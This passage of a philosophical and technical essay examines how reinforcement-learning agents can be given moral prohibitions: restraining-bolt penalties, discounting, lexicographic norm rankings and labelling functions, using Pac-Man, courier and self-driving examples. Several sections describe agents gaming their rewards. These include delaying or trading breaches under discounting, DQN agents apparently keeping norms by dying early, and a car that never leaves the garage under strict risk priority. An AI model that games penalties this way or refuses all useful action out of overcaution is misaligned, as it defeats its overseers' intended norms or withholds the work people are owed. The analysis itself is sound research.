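They prefer another of Duff's tests, which asks whether the action would count as a failure, in the agent's eyes, if the effect did not occur. If the civilians had escaped, the terror pilot would have failed and the strategic pilot would not. Some learners store a value $V(s)$, the return they expect from state $s$ onward, so failure has a natural measure for them. The agent is "disappointed" on a step if

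$$r + \gamma V(s') < V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward on that step and $s'$ the next state. This is only a rough sign of intention, since an agent would also register a drop if an unwanted side effect turned out worse than usual.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may have intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Suppose that one learner is rewarded for civilian deaths and another for destroyed depots, and that the two outcomes always occur together in training. Both learners could end up with the same table of actions. They would then act alike in every situation, but on this view one would intend the deaths and the other would not. If that is right, even a complete policy can fail to determine what an agent intends. Ward and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because a fixed table does not adapt to changes in the environment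 as the theorem requires.

A skeptic could reply that the intention belongs to whoever chose the reward, and that two identical tables cannot differ in intention. This conclusion seems more natural for a frozen table. It is less convincing for an agent that keeps learning, since the two learners would soon behave differently if the civilians moved away from the depot.

People who want agents to obey norms still need the idea of intention. Ashton and Franklin point out that the law defines some offenses by intent, especially those involving deception. Deceiving someone is commonly understood to require making a false statement, knowing it is false and intending the other person to believe it. A rule against lying that referred only to false sentences would forbid honest mistakes.

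### Whether intention bears on permissibility

Thomson rejects the premise that the two missions differ morally. The pilots destroy the same depot and kill the same people, so she thinks either both missions are permissible or neither is. The terror pilot is a worse person, and she thinks people mistake this for a difference between the acts. T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and that an agent's intentions usually matter only for how others should judge the agent.

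If Thomson is right, the proof about equal histories is no objection to rewards or temporal logic. Acts with equal histories would deserve the same verdict, and a function of the history could give the right one without access to the pilot's mind.

William FitzPatrick defended a weaker version of double effect. He proposed that an act is permissible if some agent could have done it with an acceptable plan in which the bad effect would be only a side effect. The terror pilot's mission is then permissible whenever the strategic pilot's would be, so the doctrine no longer separates the two. A designer could apply this test without knowing any agent's intentions, as long as the record showed whether there was a depot and how much its destruction was worth.

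Delaney instead holds that the intention is part of what the pilot does, and that it makes murder a different act from knowingly bringing about a death. His cases of the regretful terror bomber and the strategic bomber who enjoys the killing are also evidence against Thomson's explanation. The strategic bomber may well have the worse character, but many people still think that only the terror bomber's mission is wrong. If so, they are not just confusing the act with the person.

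This reply shows that people's judgments depend on more than character, but it does not prove that those judgments are correct. Thomson could say that people are mistaken about the missions. Whoever is right, someone designing an agent has another reason to care about intention. Unlike the strategic pilot's plan, the terror pilot's plan gives a reason to follow the civilians if they move.

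## Whether a penalty can amount to a prohibition

Once a designer has decided which acts to forbid and has labels that identify them correctly, the agent still needs a reason to avoid those acts. A restraining bolt provides one through a numerical penalty, such as a loss of 50 units of reward each time a courier steals. But people who hold that theft is always wrong mean more than that stealing lowers the thief's reward. They also think that nobody may steal to prevent other thefts, and that no gain, however large, could justify a theft.

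### One breach now or two later

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick contrasted his side constraints with a view on which the goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations. On that view, people may violate one right to prevent several other violations. A side constraint limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including minimizing violations.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney turns the contrast into a test. A theory contains a constraint against a kind of act if it forbids one such act even to prevent several later ones. The test also covers a person's own future acts, so a constraint against lying forbids you to lie now even if lying is the only way out of a situation in which you would certainly tell five equally wrong lies.

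Agents trained with penalties can fail this test. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues recast the normative restraining bolt as a problem with several objectives, one for each norm and one for the agent's own task. The objective for norm $i$ is to keep down the expected discounted count of violations,

$$C_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent breaks norm } i \text{ at step } t]\Big]$$

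They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well as possible on all of these objectives at once. Their first theorem is that a maximally compliant policy minimizes the discounted count of violations of each norm. This follows directly because each objective gives a reward of −1 per violation, so maximizing the discounted reward minimizes the discounted count. The guarantee is welcome for most purposes, but in Nozick's terms it makes a low number of violations the goal.

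Take Pac-Man under the "vegan" norm against eating ghosts. Imagine that it can eat one ghost now and escape along an open path, or back away into a corridor where it will have no lawful move and will eat a ghost at step 5 and another at step 6. With a penalty of $r$ and a discount factor of 0.9, eating now costs $r$, while backing away costs

$$(0.9^5 + 0.9^6)\, r \approx 1.12\, r$$

So Pac-Man eats the ghost now. A larger penalty makes no difference, because $r$ multiplies both costs.

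Discounting also rewards delay. The penalty for a single breach five steps from now is only $0.59r$, so an agent that has to break the norm once will delay the breach if it can. Two breaches at steps 7 and 8 carry a total penalty of $0.91r$, less than the penalty for one breach now, so the policy with the lowest discounted count of breaches is not always the one with the fewest breaches.

What would stop the trade? Removing the discount would end the procrastination but make the trade more attractive, since two breaches would then cost exactly twice as much as one. A lower discount factor works better:

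| Discount factor | One breach now | Breaches at steps 5 and 6 | What Pac-Man does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r$ | $2r$ | Eats one ghost now |
| 0.9 | $r$ | $1.12r$ | Eats one ghost now |
| 0.8 | $r$ | $0.59r$ | Refrains now, eats two later |
| 0.4 | $r$ | $0.014r$ | Refrains now, eats two later |

Below one half, even a breach at every later step forever costs less than one breach now, because

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1$$

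An agent with such a factor never commits a sure breach now to prevent later ones, however many there are. At a factor of 0 it ignores later breaches, much as the normative supervisor does.

No designer would want to discount the whole task this steeply, since a delivery ten steps away would lose 99.9 percent of its value at a factor of one half. A designer could apply the low factor only to violations. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a result by Pitis and colleagues that when an agent maximizes a sum of rewards with different discount factors, its best policy may change as time passes.

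In the courier example, stealing saves the robot 8 and incurs a penalty of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9 for rewards and 0.4 for penalties, a theft at step 3, evaluated from the start, adds a gain of $0.9^3 \times 8 \approx 5.8$ and a penalty of only $0.4^3 \times 50 = 3.2$. The best plan made at the start therefore includes a theft at step 3. The robot avoids stealing only if it re-evaluates its options at every step, because the penalty for an immediate theft is not discounted.

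That would be a fair model of a side constraint on acts such as taking, where the breach happens at the moment of choice. It would be reckless for norms about results, because the penalty would hardly affect a robot's choice to set off at a speed that will knock someone over ten steps later.

Other repairs have their own drawbacks. If the designer penalizes only the first breach, Pac-Man refrains now, because a first breach at step 5 would lose it $0.59r$, but after that breach it has no reason to obey. An action mask comes closest to what Nozick described, because it removes the forbidden act regardless of the consequences. In the corridor, however, it would leave Pac-Man with no move. The labels must also record only the agent's own acts. If *theft* is true whenever anyone steals, the courier might take one box to stop two thieves, which is the trade that Nozick's side constraints rule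 out.

### Rankings that copy a constraint

Several philosophers have argued that constraints and goals differ less than they seem to. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne argued in 1991 that, with a suitable assignment of values, more or less any moral theory can be represented as one that requires people to maximize value. James Dreier's 1993 version let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person, so that I rank an outcome in which I kill one person below one in which someone else kills five. Douglas Portmore later defended the general claim that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act. To handle Tarsney's five lies, the ranking must also change over time, so that a lie I tell now counts as worse than five I will tell later.

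Nozick anticipated that someone could turn a constraint into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to "my doing" something forbidden, and he dismissed this as a gimmick.

Designers of learning agents have a similar device. Skalse and Abate observe that an ordinary reward can always make a single deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the present state. One way is to give 0 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other. Such a reward could make Pac-Man refrain now, or do anything else the designer wanted. But the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, so the reward only restates those judgments. Governatori makes a similar complaint about formulas that people derive from paths they have already judged lawful.

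Campbell Brown replied to the consequentializers in "Consequentialize This" (2011), arguing that if every theory counts as consequentialist, consequentialism has no content. He therefore defined it by three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance) and described theories that violate each one. Agent neutrality requires one ranking for everybody, which excludes Dreier's device.

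The condition about dilemmas matters more for a single robot. When an agent ranks finitely many options, at least one ranks highest, so an agent that maximizes reward always has an option that is acceptable by its own ranking. A reward function therefore can't represent a moral view on which every move in the corridor is wrong. Some people will count that in favor of rewards, since an agent has to do something.

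The consequentializers are probably right that some ranking matches the behavior a side constraint requires. An ordinary restraining bolt doesn't use that ranking, because it applies the same penalty to every breach and adds up the penalties.

### Finding a large enough penalty

A designer also has to choose the amount. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties for their first normative bolts by trial and error. In 2025 they replaced the numbers with an order of priority. An *ordered* normative restraining bolt is a tuple

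$$\Phi = \langle L, \{\varphi_i\}_{i=1}^{N}, >_\Phi \rangle$$

with a labelling function, a violation specification for each norm and a ranking of the norms. The goal is a policy that comes first in the lexicographic ordering of violations, with the agent's own task last. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, even when the norms conflict.

An algorithm then works out penalties that produce this policy. It has three stages.

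1. *Find the candidates.* Each policy has a list of values, one for each norm and one for the task. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan developed in 2008, finds every policy that is best for at least one choice of penalties. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates a single number for each state, while this version updates a whole set of lists.
2. *Choose the target.* Among the candidates, the algorithm picks the policy $\pi^*$ that comes first in the lexicographic order.
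3. *Compute the penalties.* A linear program finds the smallest penalties that put the target ahead of every other candidate by a small margin $\epsilon$:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi^*} \ge \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi} + \epsilon \;\text{ for all } \pi \ne \pi^*, \qquad \vec{w} = (r_1, \dots, r_N, 1)$$

For a courier whom the shopkeeper always refuses, stealing has the values (−1, 20), buying has (0, 12) and doing nothing has (0, 0). The first stage eliminates doing nothing because buying beats it at any penalty. The target is buying, and the linear program requires $12 \ge 20 - r + \epsilon$, so the smallest penalty is $8 + \epsilon$. Apart from the margin $\epsilon$, this equals the courier's Lagrange multiplier at a limit of zero.

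In one test of the method on the traveling merchant, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The algorithm computed penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid on the way to market, and went around the second, even though the route through it had more resources.

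The norm with the higher priority thus has the smaller penalty. The merchant already gains from trading at the market, so it probably needs only a small extra incentive to go there. A computed penalty measures how much pressure the agent needs, given everything else it stands to gain or lose, not how serious the breach is.

In another setup, the merchant had the pacifist bolt's two norms. The algorithm computed penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to surrender, compared with the hand-picked 5 and 120. In the first setup, it had computed 57.5 for the same ban on dangerous areas. The setups differed in the accompanying norm and in a setting that made the merchant keep moving toward the market.

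Computing the values 15.5 and 57.5 took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The other computations ran on a machine with 16 gigabytes. That is a lot of time and memory for two norms in a small game. In the worst case, the number of candidate policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states in the extended MDP. The computation happens only once, before training, but the researchers call its computing requirements "steep".

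### A strict ranking in one environment

It may seem surprising that a finite penalty can enforce a strict priority at all. In one fixed environment it can, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. Let $\delta$ be the smallest amount by which any policy that falls short on the norm exceeds the lowest possible violation count, and let $G$ be the largest difference in task reward between any two policies. Any penalty

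$$r > \frac{G}{\delta}$$

then makes every avoidable breach a bad bargain. For several ranked norms, Sherali and Soyster proved in 1983 that weights $1, b, b^2, \dots$ produce the lexicographic optimum once $b$ is large enough.

Skalse and Abate seem to prove the opposite. They show that if a single ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives, so can a weighted sum of those objectives. A lexicographic ranking is not a weighted sum, so they conclude that no ordinary reward can reproduce one, except in degenerate cases, such as when the objectives agree completely or are exact opposites.

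The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for more. A penalty can put the right policy at the top, but they require the reward to rank all the policies correctly, including the bad ones. Compare three couriers under a penalty of 50:

| Courier | Thefts per delivery | Task reward | Task reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Steals one time in a hundred, otherwise buys | 0.01 | 12.08 | 11.58 |
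| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest courier ranks first whether avoiding theft takes strict priority or theft only carries a penalty. Strict priority puts the idle courier second and the occasional thief last, but the penalty reverses these two. The designer would need a penalty above 1,208 to correct this, and a courier that steals one time in ten thousand would then still rank above the idle one. No finite penalty puts the idle courier above every courier that occasionally steals.

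Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. If training falls slightly short of it, the difference between the rankings could determine which imperfect agent the designer gets. A penalty may well produce an agent that does its job but occasionally steals, while a strict ranking would more likely produce one that is honest but not very useful.

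The method is also limited to one fixed environment. Like the courier's multiplier, the smallest effective penalty depends on what the robot would lose by obeying, so it rises when the second shop closes. The merchant's 57.5 and 2.9 suggest that such changes also occur in practice. A designer who reused the 2.9 in the other setup could not be sure that the merchant would still obey.

Skalse and Abate prove something similar about modal tasks, in which the reward depends on what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies just as the modal task does, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. The instruction "make the penalty larger than anything the robot could gain by stealing" also depends on the environment. A designer can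 follow it only by knowing what the robot could gain there, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody knows in such detail.

### The car that never leaves the garage

A very large penalty, such as a million, might work as a prohibition in a world without chance, though it could impair learning. When outcomes depend on chance, there is another problem, which Neufeld and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car in their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning. If avoiding collisions strictly outranks everything else, and the risk of a collision in the garage is zero, the car will stay parked forever, because every trip carries some risk.

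A finite penalty avoids this by accepting some risk. If a trip is worth $g$ and a collision costs $r$, the car drives whenever the probability of a collision is below

$$p^* = \frac{g}{r}$$

The courier has the same kind of tolerance. If it did not hear the shopkeeper's answer clearly, it takes the box whenever the chance that the answer was no is below the same 16 percent. Some tolerance seems reasonable, but this one rises with $g$, and once $g$ exceeds $r$ the courier takes the box even when it is certain the answer was no.

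Moral philosophers have been debating the same difficulty since Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, pressed it against absolutism. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three things an absolutist could say about an act that only *might* be of a forbidden kind:

- *Any risk is too much.* Then almost everything is wrong. Any act might break some promise that you have forgotten.
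- *Only certainty counts.* Then the prohibition never applies, since nobody is ever completely certain.
- *There is a threshold*, and the prohibition applies once the probability exceeds it.

The threshold is the natural choice, and the limit in a constrained MDP and the cutoff in a probabilistic shield are both of this kind. Smith and Jackson's objection to it uses two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You may kill someone who is doing this on purpose, but never someone who is doing it unawares, and you can't tell which they are. Let the threshold be 10 percent, and let each skier have an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible, but the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

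$$1 - 0.91^2 \approx 0.17$$

so shooting both is forbidden. Huemer finds the same trouble in criminal justice. Each conviction may be safe enough by itself, yet any working system of courts is practically certain to punish some innocent people.

Tarsney defends thresholds without assigning a number to how bad a violation is. He assumes only that keeping a duty is better than any ordinary outcome and breaking one is worse. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. If the probability that you promised is at least one half, then painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Choosing the game would therefore be irrational whatever your attitude to risk. If the probability is below one half, this argument doesn't settle which you should choose.

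Tarsney admits that a threshold of one half is very lax for grave acts. It would let a judge punish a defendant who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent, which nobody thinks is permissible. Tarsney treats the threshold as a minimum that further principles could make stricter.

In the skiers case, Tarsney argues that constraints apply to one choice at a time, so two shots that are each permissible need no further test as a pair. It follows that you may not shoot both skiers with a single bullet if your only alternative is to shoot neither, but you may if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive" but accepts it. For a robot, judging one choice at a time also has the same weakness as the probabilistic shield, which is that small risks add up.

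He also explains why an infinite penalty would not help. Any option with any chance of a breach would then have an expected value of minus infinity, the same as a certain breach. A car that maximized expected value would therefore have no reason to prefer a careful trip to a deliberate collision. Some absolutists answer that their norms forbid intended harm and not risk, but this answer does not work for a rule against collisions.

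### Pac-Man with a softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues respond to the garage problem by giving up strict priority. They score each trained policy by

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{score}}{\text{highest possible score}}\right] + \sum_{i} b^{\,w(i)}\, \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\text{violations of norm } i}{\text{most possible violations}}\right]$$

where $w(i)$ is the rank of norm $i$, with a larger number for a more important norm. A very large $b$ brings back the strict ranking. They chose $b = 10$, which means that a small rise in breaches of one norm is acceptable if it brings a fall more than ten times as large in breaches of the norm ranked just below it. An absolutist would not accept any such rate of exchange.

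They tested the approach in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet, the usual 200 per ghost and 500 for winning, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for dying. The agents learned with neural networks, using either deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. Their inputs were 83 features of the game and the automaton states.

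Convex hull value iteration would have been hopeless on a game of this size. Instead, a search program tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms, trained five agents with each set and kept the penalties with the best $\zeta$. For the vegan norm this was 1,637 per breach, about eight times what a ghost is worth. The researchers then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games:

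| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 0.0089 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.0048 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points; otherwise eat none | DQN | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points; otherwise eat none | PPO | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

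With the vegan norm alone, the penalty had almost the same effect as a prohibition. The agents ate fewer than one ghost in a hundred games, and they won more often than agents without norms. Scores fell by about 620 to 660 points, but four ghosts are worth 800, so the agents lost no more than the points they gave up by leaving the ghosts alone. Agents that learned from images of the screen ate even fewer ghosts, at 0.0009 per game. Pac-Man may have been unable to avoid some of the remaining breaches.

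The bottom two rows combine the vegan norm with a higher-priority "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. The PPO agents came close, breaking the hungry norm in under 4 percent of games and eating more than one ghost in under 6 percent.

The DQN agents broke the hungry norm in 41 percent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 percent. So in at least half of their games they broke neither norm, which is possible only if Pac-Man eats no ghost and never reaches 100 points. Apparently these agents often kept both norms by dying early or making little progress. This may be due more to poor training than to the conflict between the norms. When the researchers added a third norm, that Pac-Man must pause for a turn after eating a ghost, the DQN agents broke the hungry norm in only 12 percent of games and won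 77 percent.

The researchers also tested how much the choice of $b$ matters, using the hungry norm and a "vegetarian" norm that allows blue ghosts. As $b$ rose toward a strict ranking, compliance with the hungry norm improved only slightly, while compliance with the vegetarian norm became much worse. For a designer with several goals, this is a good argument against strict rankings. It will not persuade someone who thinks one of the norms forbids something like murder, because that person never accepted that the two kinds of breach can be measured on the same scale.

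### Whether an agent can always refrain

Absolutists have an answer to conflicts between norms. *Veritatis Splendor* holds that circumstances can stop a person from doing certain good acts, but that a person can always refrain from certain acts, especially if they would rather die than do evil. If so, a person always has at least one lawful option.

Neufeld and colleagues need a related assumption for their 2025 guarantee. A maximally compliant policy has to do its best on every norm at once, which is impossible if keeping one norm means breaking another. Their Condition 1 excludes such cases. With $Q_i(s,a)$ for the best value the agent can still achieve on norm $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is that in every state

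$$\bigcap_{i=1}^{N} \arg\max_{a} Q_i(s, a) \neq \emptyset$$

In other words, some action is always among the best for every norm. They prove that a maximally compliant policy exists whenever this holds.

The absolutist claim is stronger than Condition 1. If at every step some action breaks no norm, then a policy that always takes such an action has zero violations of every norm. No policy can have fewer, so Condition 1 holds. But Condition 1 does not imply the absolutist claim. With only one norm, Condition 1 holds automatically, even in a corridor where every move breaks that norm, because some move is still the least bad.

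Minimizing breaches of a norm differs from abstaining from them only when the agent cannot always refrain. If it can always refrain, the lowest possible count is zero, and only an agent that never breaks the norm achieves it. Breaking the norm now to prevent two later breaches is then never the best policy, because the agent could avoid those two by refraining when the time comes. This applies to the courier, which can always leave the box on the shelf. So for a rule like "never take after a refusal", if the designer knows the environment well enough to set the penalty, the best policy under the penalty is the one a side constraint would require.

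Pac-Man in the corridor cannot avoid a breach by standing still, at least as the game counts breaches. If it stands still, an edible ghost walks into it, and the label records that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. An absolutist could fairly object that standing still does not amount to eating the ghost.

In both conflicts that Neufeld and colleagues test, one norm is a positive duty, either to reach the market by sunset or to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. They rank this duty first both times. Someone who believed that eating ghosts was intrinsically wrong would reverse the order. That person would see no conflict to resolve, because a positive duty does not bind when only a forbidden act could fulfill it.

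## Who decides that an act is of the forbidden type

The labelling function records that a motionless Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. It classifies the act before any norm applies, so a larger penalty or a stricter ranking would not change the classification. All the methods so far depend on such a function. Reward machines and restraining bolts take labels as input (the bolt computes them from its own features), the cost in a constrained MDP comes from an automaton that takes labels as input, and shields and masks use labels to determine which actions to remove.

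In the terms of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the labelling function "grounds" a reward machine by turning the states of an actual run into the propositions the machine needs to yield rewards. The courier's machine specifies what happens after *refused*, but not whether a shrug or a "maybe later" is a refusal. Two labelling functions that differ on this can lead to different rewards for the same run.

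### The man at the pump

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains a well-known example of why classifying an act is hard. A man works the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house will die. "Moving his arm", "pumping water", "filling the tank" and "poisoning the household" are all true descriptions of the man's one action, but only the last describes something wrong.

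A camera pointed at the pump gives enough information for the labels *moves arm* and *pumps*. For *poisons*, the labelling function also needs information about what someone put in the water earlier and how the water affects people who drink it. If the designer left *poisons* out of the set of propositions $\mathcal{P}$, no formula can forbid it. The designer could forbid pumping instead, but then the house would have no water even when the source is clean.

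A complete record of the water supply would not show whether a man who is poisoning a household is doing so intentionally. If he knows nothing of the poison, he is not, and few people would call him a murderer.

### Theft

A designer can approximate theft as taking without consent. Let $b_t$ be true when a valid permission is in force at step $t$. The action mask's update rule already handles consent that the shopkeeper withdraws, because a refusal makes $b_t$ false. It does not handle duress. If someone threatens the shopkeeper and the shopkeeper then says yes, the rule treats the yes as permission. With a further proposition *threat*, true for as long as the shopkeeper is under threat, the definition becomes

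$$b_t = (\textit{allowed}_t \wedge \neg\textit{threat}_t) \,\vee\, (\neg\textit{refused}_t \wedge \neg\textit{takes}_t \wedge b_{t-1})$$

$$\textit{theft}_t = \textit{takes}_t \wedge \neg b_{t-1}$$

The person who says yes may be a child or a customer, the courier may have lied about what it will pay, or the box may belong to the courier's owner. Each case requires another proposition and a way to detect when it is true.

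Two people who agree that theft is always wrong can still want different labels for the same act, because they disagree about what counts as theft rather than how to detect it. Aquinas held in the *Summa* that someone who takes another's property in extreme need, whether his own or a neighbor's, does not strictly speaking commit theft. On this view, the courier's act may fall outside the prohibition if the patient will die without the medicine, although the label above marks it as forbidden.

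The approximation also leaves out the taker's state of mind. Under England's Theft Act 1968, theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake has taken it without consent but has not stolen it.

### Lying

Lying can't be approximated well by outward behavior, because the usual definitions include what the speaker believes. Suppose a customer asks the courier whether the second shop is open, and the courier answers that it is closed. If the courier mistakenly believes this, it has said something false without lying. But if the shop has just closed and the courier still believes it is open, the answer is true, yet it is a lie under any definition that requires only that speakers contradict their own belief.

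Other definitions of lying also require an aim to deceive. A frightened witness who falsely denies having seen a crime, knowing that nobody in court will believe the denial, is lying under the simpler definitions but not under these.

The designer of an artificial agent can at least consult the agent's logs. The designer could define a label that is true when the courier says "closed" after its camera has recorded an "open" sign. This label would catch some lies, but it would also apply to a courier that misread the sign, and it wouldn't show whether the courier aimed to deceive.

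Prohibitions therefore differ in what their labels need:

| What settles the type of act | Examples |
|---|---|
| The present step | Entering a fenced area, taking anything from a shelf |
| The present step and earlier events | Taking after a refusal, entering without a permit |
| Outward events, plus rules about what they count as | Trespass, many traffic offenses, theft as taking without consent |
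| Beliefs or aims, often with outward events too | Lying, perjury, fraud, murder, theft under the 1968 act |

A labelling function over histories can in principle be correct for every row except the last. There, it will misclassify some acts if its inputs are only outward events, however good its sensors are.

### Rules about what counts as what

Theorists of norms distinguish *regulative* norms, which require, forbid or permit something, from *constitutive* norms, which have the form "in context $c$, $A$ counts as $B$". "A yes under threat does not count as consent" is a constitutive norm. In Neufeld's driving example, one rule forbids proceeding at a red light, and another permits turning right at one if it is safe. A person sees at once that the second rule is an exception to the first, but a program needs an explicit statement that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps another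 that moving within a meter of another object counts as unsafe.

A theorem prover can use such rules to derive labels. Neufeld's 2022 version of Pac-Man has a single duty, to be benevolent, and a chain of constitutive norms that connects it to the game:

- Moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating the ghost.
- Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.

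The resulting behavior is the same as under a direct ban on eating the blue ghost, but a person can change the classification without changing the duty. For a larger maze, Neufeld added one line so that eating an orange ghost also counted as eating a person, and the duty then covered both ghosts.

Whoever writes the constitutive norms therefore decides whether an act is of the forbidden type. Changing these definitions can weaken even a duty that has no exceptions. For example, anyone who can delete the line about blue ghosts can make eating them lawful without adding an exception to the duty of benevolence.

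The chain has to end in facts supplied by something else, so Neufeld's supervisor still needs a basic labelling function for facts such as where the ghosts are. Even on a 3-by-5 grid, this produced one debatable verdict. Agents that trained with the norms and played under the supervisor ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when Pac-Man collided with it just as he ate the power pellet that makes ghosts edible. Neufeld calls this eating a ghost "by accident". Pac-Man's move was both eating a pellet and eating a ghost, much as the man at the pump was both filling the tank and poisoning the household.

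### Learning the labels from rewards

When nobody can write the labelling function by hand, an agent may be able to learn it. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) considers an agent that is given its task as a formula, such as "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", but is not told what a pickaxe looks like. A neural network assigns each image a probability for each symbol, and the reward machine for the formula turns these probabilities into predicted rewards. Training adjusts the network so that the predictions match the rewards the agent receives. In small grid worlds, these agents performed nearly as well as agents given correct labels, and generally much better than recurrent networks that did not use the formula.

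A network can match every reward and still assign the wrong symbols. The example has five symbols, for the three targets, a gem and an empty cell. The network could swap the targets' symbols in $3! = 6$ ways without changing any reward. The task doesn't involve the gem or the empty cell, so the network could label each of them as either one, which gives 4 combinations. Together, these make $6 \times 4 = 24$ mappings that fit all possible data, and only one is right. Umili and colleagues call the wrong ones reasoning shortcuts. Across several tasks, they found that an average of about 27 of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible mappings fit, or 6 for tasks that also forbade certain cells.

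If theft and trespass carry the same penalty, an agent trained this way might confuse their symbols and still avoid both acts. The confusion would matter once someone permitted one of the acts.

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) uses no propositions. Its method looks for conflicts, which are pairs of steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. A courier that is sometimes fined for taking a box and sometimes isn't would produce such a conflict. The method then assigns every recorded step to a state of an unknown machine, trying two machine states first and adding more until no conflict remains. Among the machines that fit, it picks the one with the fewest "hidden triggers", the transitions that change the machine's state.

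Agents that used this method learned to perform optimally on four tasks for the office robot. Total computing time ranged from 0.1 seconds for fetching coffee to about 12,000 seconds for patrolling four rooms. When the robot had to fetch both coffee and mail, it sometimes settled on one order and learned a machine that left out the other order. A prohibition learned this way would likewise cover only the kinds of breach the agent had tried.

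The method also needs the trigger to change the state. Unless the state records the answer for at least one step, the courier at the shelf is in the same state after a yes as after a no, and there is no transition for the method to find.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats the machine and the labelling function as unknown. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) infers machines from a teacher's comparisons between sequences, but the teacher and learner must share a list of possible events from the start.

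Someone still has to classify the acts. The agents studied by Umili and colleagues and by Hyde and Santos learn from rewards that already distinguish right from wrong cases. Before a courier can learn from fines what theft is, someone has to recognize thefts and impose the fines.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose the courier's microphone misses a refusal. The automaton stays in "no refusal yet", so taking the box costs nothing, and neither does taking another one later. If the microphone instead reports a refusal that never happened, the automaton moves to "refused" and the robot turns down a gift. In both cases one wrong label affects every later reward until some event corrects the state. Such errors are likely in long runs. If a label is wrong on 2 percent of steps, independently, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

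$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that receive correct rewards in training but have to estimate the labels. In one environment, a car with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package and return home past a traffic light. Agents that treated their best guess about the labels as fact often reversed through the intersection on red, even though the training rewards penalized this. Li and colleagues attribute the behavior to the method's inability to represent doubt about whether the car has run the light.

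Probabilities help only if the agent combines them correctly. In another environment, a robot digs for gold at a spot that it thinks has a 30 percent chance of containing any. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its confidence that it has gold reaches 51 percent after two digs and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$, though the spot either has gold or doesn't. A courier that replayed one unclear recording of the shopkeeper ten times could become 97 percent confident of a yes in the same way. The best method in the study trained a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history. It did about as well as an agent with true labels, but its training data had to include the correct machine states.

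Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, had a general vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, label images with no special training. Their agents keep a belief $\tilde{u}_t$, a probability for each machine state, and update it by

$$\tilde{u}_t[u'] \;\propto\; \sum_{u} \tilde{u}_{t-1}[u] \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\, P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$$

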